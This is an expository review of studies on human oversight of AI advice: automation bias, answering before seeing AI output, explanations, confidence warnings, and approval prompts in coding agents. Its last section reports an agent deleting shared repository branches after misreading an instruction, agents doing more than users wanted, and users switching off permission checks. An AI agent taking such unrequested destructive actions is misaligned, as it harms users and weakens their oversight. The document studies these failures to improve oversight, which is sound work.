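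Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first heard the recording, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording as often as they liked, and classified it again. The researchers could also use this second group's first answers to see how well people did without the AI.

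Final accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last, and judging first did not prevent the fall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Yet the unaided first answers of those who judged first had not become detectably worse. The AI was wrong about every sound in that block, so any first answer that disagreed with it was right, and every switch to the AI's answer was a mistake. If, for example, 75 per cent of first answers were right, a final score of 52 per cent would mean that participants switched away from about three in ten of their right answers.

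Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The gap between 52 and 65 per cent is uncertain because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap. The groups differed significantly in how their accuracy changed over the four blocks, but it is still safer to conclude that judging first failed to protect these participants than that it harmed them.

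Another limitation is that the blocks always came in the same order, so the effects of tiredness or practice are mixed up with those of the AI's decline. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as a further sign that the system was broken, and they cannot tell how much this mismatch contributed. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, but they had none of the time pressure and competing demands of a hospital ward, which would probably make errors harder to catch.

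### Doubting oneself before doubting the AI

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers had fallen detectably by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall detectably until the fourth. The researchers think the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led people to question their own judgement when the AI contradicted them.

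That reaction would have been sensible at first. Suppose a physician believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, that she is right 75 per cent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right 89 per cent of the time. Her mistake would be to keep believing the 96 per cent figure as disagreements accumulate. Answering first doesn't correct that belief, and it gives her more occasions to notice that a supposedly excellent system disagrees with her.

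Some evidence from another study fits this explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of the participant's confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory, covered only 27 people and found a correlation, so it does not establish that lowering someone's confidence makes them switch.

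The physicians' ratings support the explanation less clearly. Between the first and last blocks, confidence in the final answers fell by 0.35 points and trust in the AI by 0.37, both on five-point scales. Trust ratings varied much more between physicians, who gave only two per block, compared with ten confidence ratings. A decline in trust would therefore have been harder to detect early, even if it began at the same time as the decline in confidence. Schlicker and colleagues call their account tentative. Telling some physicians that the AI was 96 per cent accurate and others 70 per cent would test it more directly.

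### When the AI is good

The formula suggests that judging first helps less, or even does some harm, when the AI is better than the reviewer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is broadly consistent with that. One of its senior authors, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had also worked on the study of dog X-rays.

The trial gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases based on real patients, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians wrote down their answers first and then pasted them into the AI together with the case. The AI compared their answers with its own, pointed out the differences and criticised each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.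 Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did clearly better with AI than without it, whichever order they used. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than those who saw it second, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

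The AI's second opinion was not very independent either. The model was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers often seem to have influenced it. The researchers checked 58 cases, half from each group. In 48 per cent of those where the physician had answered first, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. Where the AI had seen no answer, its list matched a physician's three diagnoses in only 3 per cent of cases. A second opinion that partly repeats the first adds less, which might explain why this order did somewhat worse, although the trial did not test that. An agency can avoid the problem by not showing the software the reviewer's first answer. Officer B's software flagged the claim before he opened it, so it could not have copied his view.

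The trial also shows that people can answer first and still be willing to learn from the AI. After physicians who had answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's answer. It contradicted them in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted its answer in 79 per cent of those. Across all assessments, 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. The AI was right in at least 379 of the 499 disagreements, so the clinicians had good reason to accept most of its corrections. The same willingness to revise would have hurt the heart-sound participants in their last block.

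### Good and bad advice mixed together

To test whether judging a case first helps people tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to include both kinds of advice in both orders. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, did this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The two groups that used AI started with 80 people each, and 148 people remained in the main analysis. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched the choices of an expert panel. The other half sounded professional but each contained one central error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

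When the AI's advice was misleading, trainees who judged first matched the experts' plan and reason 53.5 per cent of the time, against 37.3 per cent for those who saw the AI first. They also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (26 per cent against 47). With good advice, the two groups scored about the same, at 65.2 and 66.2 per cent. Judging first therefore helped a lot when the AI was wrong and apparently did little harm when it was right. Stubbornness alone would be expected to do more harm when the AI was right.

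The effect of judging first when the advice is good is less certain, with a confidence interval running from a loss of roughly 12 points to a gain of about 3. This matters because most AI systems in use are wrong far less than half the time. If judging first lowers accuracy with good advice by the observed single point, it improves accuracy overall once more than about 6 per cent of recommendations are misleading. If the loss is really 12 points, that threshold rises to about 43 per cent. Yan did not publicly preregister the analysis plan, and every participant saw the scenarios in the same order. However, the benefit with misleading advice held up in several checks, including one that put back everyone excluded for rushing or inattention.

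*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) also found, across two experiments with mock criminal cases, that wrong AI assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before judging for themselves. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged the guilt of three defendants. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Some participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment and then gave their own judgement, while others did the reverse. Agudo and colleagues point out that public-sector systems usually ask officials only to validate or modify an assessment, so the officials never have to state their own judgement, which is also Officer A's situation.

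### Taking the recommendation away

All of these designs eventually show the reviewer an answer, but Holmberg and colleagues favour never showing one. Researchers call screens that show no answer *hypothesis-driven* and those that propose one *recommendation-driven*. On a hypothesis-driven screen, Officer A might see evidence for two explanations, that the claimant is hiding a rent increase or that somebody mistyped the figure, with no red banner.

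In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, the word-theme experiment by Benk and Miller, recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed to report a theme but left accuracy about the same. One group saw a recommendation and could also explore alternative interpretations. Their evidence threshold was 0.21 lower than that of people who had no AI, similar to the 0.19 reduction with a recommendation alone. Exploring the alternatives therefore did not cancel the effect of an answer already on the screen.

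All participants had ten practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds without it. Participants on every screen got better at telling whether a theme was present, and those on the hypothesis-driven screen improved the most. Between practice and test, participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold for saying a theme was present, but those on the hypothesis-driven screen did not. In a fraud office, a lower threshold could put more honest claimants under suspicion without changing the accuracy figure.

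The experiment gives good evidence that recommendations shift the threshold, but only suggestive evidence that presenting hypotheses avoids the shift. The threshold on the hypothesis-driven screen was 0.09 lower than without AI, which was not statistically significant. The gap between this screen and the plain recommendation was 0.10, and each screen's estimate has a standard error of 0.06. Participants also took longest on the hypothesis-driven screen, which is a real drawback for an officer with 60 cases to clear in a day.

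### Why the results differ

Differences in how accurate the AI was compared with the reviewer probably explain part of the disagreement. Yan's experiment supports this, because the same trainees received both good and bad advice, and judging first made a clear difference only when the advice was bad. But relative accuracy cannot explain why judging first helped trainee teachers resist bad advice and did not help physicians.

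One possible reason is that the two groups had learned to expect different things from the AI. The physicians began with an AI that was almost always right and that the researchers had described as 96 per cent accurate, so they had grounds to trust it before it failed. The trainees saw both good and bad advice from the start. Another possible reason is that the tasks differed. A trainee could reread the scenario and check the AI's reasoning against it, whereas a physician could only compare the word "normal" or "abnormal" with a faint sound she may not have been sure she heard. Both explanations are plausible but untested, because neither experiment varied these factors.

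How easy it is to revise an answer may explain why the radiologists ignored the AI while the ear clinicians followed it. After revealing the AI's estimates, a radiologist had 33 findings to reconsider for each dog, while an ear clinician had one main diagnosis to reconsider for each image. In the trial with GPT-4, physicians who answered first were shown the disagreements and had to say explicitly whether they were keeping or revising their answers. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shown before the reviews. Like the radiologists, shoppers who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion. None of these studies compared an easy way of revising with a laborious one while holding everything else constant, so this explanation is also untested.

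The reviewer's role could also matter. Breast screening often uses two readers, and the second sees what the first has marked. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a human radiologist. Although these readers always saw somebody else's answer first, having the job of checking it may have made them more critical. The study did not compare them with people in a different role.

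Requiring more effort from people does not reliably protect them more. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices while talking to a chatbot that tried to steer them. They followed its steering 72 per cent of the time without help and 54 per cent of the time when a brief warning appeared at the right moment. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed it 63 per cent of the time, which was not detectably different from either of the other results. Writing a response is a different form of cognitive forcing from answering before the AI does, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

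Recording reviewers' first answers can help reveal when an AI is malfunctioning, even if the reviewers later change those answers. Suppose again that physicians' first answers are right 75 per cent of the time and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. In a task with two options, they would disagree with an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time in about 30 per cent of cases. If the AI's accuracy fell to zero, they would disagree with it in 75 per cent of cases. A hospital that logged first answers would see that rise within a few dozen cases, even if no individual physician noticed anything wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such malfunctions than physicians under time pressure. Final answers alone would hide much of the problem, because they would not show the disagreements in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.

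## Experiments on explanations, confidence ratings and warnings

Officer B's screen lists the factors that raised the fraud score, starting with the rent entry, so that he can judge whether the flag makes sense. A designer could also show how often the software is right, its confidence rating for this claim, or a warning that this flag looks doubtful. The EU's AI Act requires that the outputs of high-risk systems be interpretable, on the assumption that people oversee AI better when they understand it. In experiments, however, written explanations have often led people to agree with the AI more without making them right more often. Warnings about particular answers look more promising, though there is less evidence for them.

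### Rationales for rejecting a proposal

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social ventures and screens hundreds of applications. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment in one competition, the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. They asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 proposals were good enough for the next stage. Some screeners worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale. Together the 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions.

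The researchers' conclusions about the rationales have become steadily less favourable. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 draft, reported mainly on how far screeners followed the AI. Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. On subjective criteria, which depend on opinion, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale, but on objective criteria the rationale made no significant difference. The draft also reported that screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with a rationale. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign of closer scrutiny.

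The 2025 conference version by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, put more weight on decision quality. Both groups with AI did better than the screeners without it, but the rationales increased compliance without improving on the bare recommendations. The newest version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that recommendations improve decision quality only when they come without rationales. It also finds that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly rejects a flawed recommendation.

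Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave figures for this in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly, screeners overrode it 80 per cent of the time if the recommendation came without a rationale and 40 per cent of the time if it came with one.

Rationales influenced screeners most when the AI recommended rejection, perhaps because a rationale for rejection can point to a specific weakness, and almost every early-stage proposal has one. A rejection counted as wrong if the expert panel disagreed with it, but experts can also misjudge unusual ideas. Still, screeners in both AI groups saw the same kind of proposals and used the same AI, so the rationale probably caused the difference between them.

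### How agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same

A convincing explanation is evidence that an output is right only if right outputs come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Suppose Officer A thinks a flag is 70 per cent likely to be right (odds of 7 to 3), and the software then adds a paragraph of reasons. If 90 per cent of its paragraphs sound convincing whether the flag is right or wrong, she should stay at 70 per cent after reading a convincing one. If she assumes that right flags are three times as likely as wrong ones to come with a convincing paragraph, she moves to odds of 7 to 1, or about 88 per cent.

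Language models produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. In their 2024 draft, Lane and colleagues explain that GPT-4's rationale comes from the same text-generating process as its recommendation, so it offers a plausible case for the answer but little insight into how the model reached it. Older explanation tools were designed to show how a system worked, and a reader can easily mistake a rationale for that kind of explanation.

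A rationale can make people more compliant without making them more accurate. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 80 per cent of the AI's recommendations are right, and that without a rationale screeners accept 90 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With a rationale, they accept 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | Without rationale | With rationale |
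|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 88% |
| Correct final decisions | 84% | 84% |

The rationale raises the acceptance rate more for wrong recommendations than for right ones, because screeners were already accepting nearly all of the right ones. In signal detection terms, the screeners' criterion rises from about 0.5 to 0.9, so they are much more reluctant to object, and their sensitivity falls slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.4. A manager who tracked only accuracy would see no change, because in every 100 decisions screeners accept 12 wrong recommendations instead of 8 but reject 4 right ones instead of 8.

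*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions. The explanations did not substantially change accuracy compared with the predictions alone, however persuasive they were. Some early evidence suggested that the more persuasive versions were worse.

The amount of text may matter as much as its style. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The researchers attribute the advantage to the AI's ability to produce large amounts of information quickly. Coached experts were as persuasive as an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The experiments tested persuasion, so they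 are only indirect evidence about review screens. But a reviewer faces a similar imbalance when software writes five claims in a second and each takes her a minute to check.

An explanation can also draw a reviewer's attention away from the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes while they considered AI advice on shift plans. When the screen included explanations, they looked more at those and less at the plan. The paper interprets this as people reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. Participants generally liked the explanations, and four linked them to more trust and a greater willingness to act on the advice. Yet the group accepted about as many suggestions as before and was no more confident, so an employer who only asked staff whether the explanations helped would have been misled.

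Explanations can also make people more likely to disagree with an AI. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted factors relevant to the task. People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

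### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for explanations, finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. For example, finding a way through a maze may take several minutes, but a glance along a drawn route shows whether it crosses a wall.

The same reasoning explains some of the failures. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the AI by examining its summary and explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that people simply accepted the AI's answer.

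A short formula makes the condition more precise. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, D the chance that a check catches a wrong output, V what catching one is worth to the reviewer, and t the effort of the check. Checking is worth her while when

w·D·V > t

Suppose that one flag in ten is wrong, that a proper check catches nine in ten wrong flags, and that Officer A considers catching one worth 30 minutes of her time. Checking a flag is then worth up to 2.7 minutes. Reading the whole file takes ten minutes, so she skips it. If the explanation names the tenfold rise in rent and links to the entry, she can look at the entry in one minute, which is worth her time.

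A fluent rationale may be quick to read and still fail this test. Officer A can check in a minute whether a paragraph is coherent, but wrong flags also come with coherent paragraphs. If reading the paragraph catches only one wrong flag in ten, D is 0.1 and the minute is worth 0.3 minutes. A reason helps her when she can compare it with something outside the explanation, such as a rent entry or a wall in a maze. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its answers become harder to verify independently.

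Knowledge also makes checking easier. Digital Health Insights describes a dermatology study in which explanations based on ambiguous skin features often convinced lay people. Trained clinicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement and were more likely to use them to examine that judgement. Even for clinicians, the explanations were not especially helpful for improving accuracy.

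Explanations don't help if the reviewer chooses not to look at them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises a study by Alex Chan in which people allocated loans with the help of AI predictions. When their financial incentives conflicted with fairness, they were much less eager to see explanations that might reveal bias. If an agency rewards Officer A for upholding flags, she will probably not click "why?" very often.

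### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists, found a clearer benefit. The radiologists each typed in their diagnoses for 20 real cases, producing 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

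| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first answer) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

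Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the AI's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30 per cent) and without it (31 per cent). Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with it and 15 without it. With only 20 cases, one more correct diagnosis from GPT-4 can raise a group's average by up to 5 points.

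The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis only. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether the reasoning itself or GPT-4's answers helped them.

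The ranked list did worst, although listing several diagnoses is standard medical practice and should, in theory, keep a physician's mind open. Holmberg and colleagues favour a similar format that shows evidence for several hypotheses, but it recommends none of them, whereas a ranked list puts one answer first. The 80 per cent figure may exaggerate the list's influence, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in different formats. Radiologists might have given some of its wrong first answers anyway.

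### Whether bad advice is the same as automation bias

Wrong advice can badly mislead even people who have learned about AI's limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the language model. Those offered advice containing errors scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered error-free advice.

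Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this shows the effect of bad information, not automation bias. A physician who examines the case, weighs the advice and still reaches the wrong diagnosis has not let the software replace her own judgement. She could have made the same mistake after reading a false laboratory result or listening to a confident colleague.

The 14-point gap is harder to interpret because the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of good advice. If physicians would score 75 per cent unaided, 82 per cent with good advice and 68 per cent with bad advice, only 7 of the 14 points would be harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below a baseline. This shows that wrong advice did harm,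 but the result would be the same if people had checked the advice carefully and still been misled.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy less. The inexperienced radiologists may have looked carefully but been unable to see the mistakes, or they may have hardly looked.

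Researchers could tell these explanations apart by recording what people examined before they answered. They could also give physicians identical wrong advice and tell half of them that it came from a colleague. If scores fell equally in both groups, the automated source would not be the cause. The distinction matters for design because reviewers who don't check may need more time or an easier way to check. If they check and are still misled, they need better information about which answers to doubt.

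### Warnings about particular answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy of this second kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult if they wished. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

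Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. If all six cases count equally toward the score and the warnings helped only on the three where ChatGPT was wrong, the gain on those three would be about 15 points.

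The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences treats the general accuracy figure and the traffic light as one intervention, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so the general figure would have made physicians too trusting unless ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy was unusually low. The advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have had that effect in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues.

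A warning about a particular case also helps a reviewer choose which outputs to check, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, that a red light appears for 14 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, and that a reviewer has time to check 22. If she knows only that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she has to choose at random, and her 22 will include 4 or 5 wrong outputs on average. If she checks the ones with a red light, they will include 14 wrong outputs.

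The light does not show her why an output is wrong or what the right answer is. An explanation gives her reasons for an answer, but it may be just as convincing when the answer is wrong. Officer A's red banner makes her suspicious of the claimant, whereas a red light of the kind Qazi and colleagues used would make her suspicious of the flag.

The 7.6 points from this trial can't be fairly compared with the 7.2 points that radiologists gained from step-by-step reasoning, because the tasks, scores and error rates were too different. A fair comparison would need four groups doing the same task, with an explanation, a warning, both or neither. In *AI Watchdog*, a brief, well-timed warning also reduced how often people followed a chatbot's steering. This supports the idea that warnings can help, but the study included no explanations of the chatbot's advice.

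The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted errors into one model's recommendations, and the three other models were well placed to detect them. All four models may share an error that arises naturally, and the light would then be green. In the invented example, 6 of the 78 green outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who skips every green output will miss all six. An agency testing such a system should therefore plant errors among the green outputs as well as the red ones.

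### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

People can also give good advice too little weight, as radiologists did in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease, so the radiologists could see how confident it was. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

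The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the participating radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's predictions. This improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a confidence figure did not ensure that the radiologists used it well.

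Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. One is "automation neglect", or giving the AI's evidence too little weight. In a simplified version of their model, a radiologist combines her own odds that a disease is present with the evidence from the AI as follows:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who gives the evidence the correct weight has a b of 1, and one who gives it too little weight has a b below 1. Suppose she puts the chance of disease at 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. Her estimate should rise to about 63 per cent. If b is 0.5, she multiplies her odds by only 2, and her estimate rises to 46 per cent. If she reports a disease only when she thinks it more likely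 than not, she will not report this one.

Automation neglect alone makes AI less useful but not harmful. The radiologist adjusts her assessment in the right direction but by too little, so the correct calculation would also have changed any decision that the AI changes. Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment, which can make their decisions worse than they would be without AI. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist may already have taken into account much of what the AI detects.

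Suppose a faint shadow has led her to put the chance of disease at 40 per cent, and the AI responds to the same shadow. Its evidence would have a strength of 4 on its own, but it should multiply her odds by only 1.2 because she has already taken the shadow into account. That would raise her estimate to 44 per cent, so she should not report the disease. If she treats the AI as independent and again uses a b of 0.5, she multiplies her odds by 2, ends at 57 per cent and reports it. She gives the AI too much weight for a prediction that repeats what she saw, even though she gives it less than independent evidence would deserve.

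### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues find that it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI. Their calculation includes both diagnostic quality and the cost of radiologists' time. An invented example of 100 cases, with the AI confident about 60 of them, shows how this can work.

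| | AI confident (60 cases) | AI uncertain (40 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Radiologist with AI | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| AI alone | 97% | 75% | 88% |
| Confident cases to AI, others to radiologist | 97% | 80% | 90% |

Seeing the AI's predictions helps the radiologist slightly on one set of cases and hurts her slightly on the other, so her average stays at 86 per cent. If the cases are divided between them, the AI reads the ones it is best at and she doesn't see its uncertain predictions. She also has 60 fewer cases to read and can spend more time on the rest.

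Under this arrangement, no human reviews the cases in which the AI is confident. If the AI began to fail while remaining confident, nobody would correct it or have a first answer to compare with its output. A hospital could watch for this by sending radiologists a random sample of the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that assisted radiologists would be the best choice for many more patients if they combined the evidence correctly, so the case for dividing the work depends partly on whether training can correct their mistakes. Other physicians make different mistakes. The ear clinicians, for example, hardly neglected the AI, since they accepted 79 per cent of its contradictions.

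MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a later screening tool that also divides cases. It estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, the organisation received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, and the tool halved screening time while maintaining the quality of evaluation. The same paper warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. Sorting alone does not remove that risk, because a promising but unusual application may end up under "Fail". Staff could check how often this happens by reading a random sample of the "Fail" applications without seeing the AI's verdict or its reasons.

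## Approval prompts in coding agents: usage records and a planted-error test

Most of the experiments so far gave each person a few dozen cases or fewer. A programmer who uses a coding agent can face that many decisions in a morning. A coding agent is software that uses a language model to write programs, edit files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Many agents ask for permission before a step that could do damage. Each answer is a small review that the software can log, so the makers of these agents hold far larger records of human review than any experiment could produce.

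### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a broken login page. The language model picks a first action, perhaps reading a file. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. A long task can take hundreds of these steps.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes when Claude Code, its coding agent, needs the user's permission to act. In manual mode, the agent can read project files without asking, but it must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. The command runs only if the user approves it, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level automation scale.

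The prompts exist because agents sometimes do more than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's incident log, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that such actions may leave no trace in the finished code, so a programmer who checks only the code can miss them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that an agent can reach a right result by wrong means, which is another reason to review how it worked.

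Approval prompts often give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command, which is among the least informative formats. The programmer has to work out the command's effects, much as Officer A has to fetch the claimant's file.

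### What users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the task plans Claude Code showed them. In March, the company had put the approval rate for prompts at 93 per cent. It attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also considers fatigue a core vulnerability of asking users to approve every action.

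The approval rate alone does not show that users are tired or careless. Officers B and C agreed with the AI equally often, although one caught most of its errors and the other caught almost none. If 3 per cent of proposed commands deserved refusal, even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them.

Users' settings are better evidence that many want to get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed scripts in languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

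These settings also make the 97 per cent approval rate more worrying, because they should have lowered it. A rule removes routine prompts from the record, so the remaining ones probably concern less routine commands. The people who still see many prompts may also be more careful.

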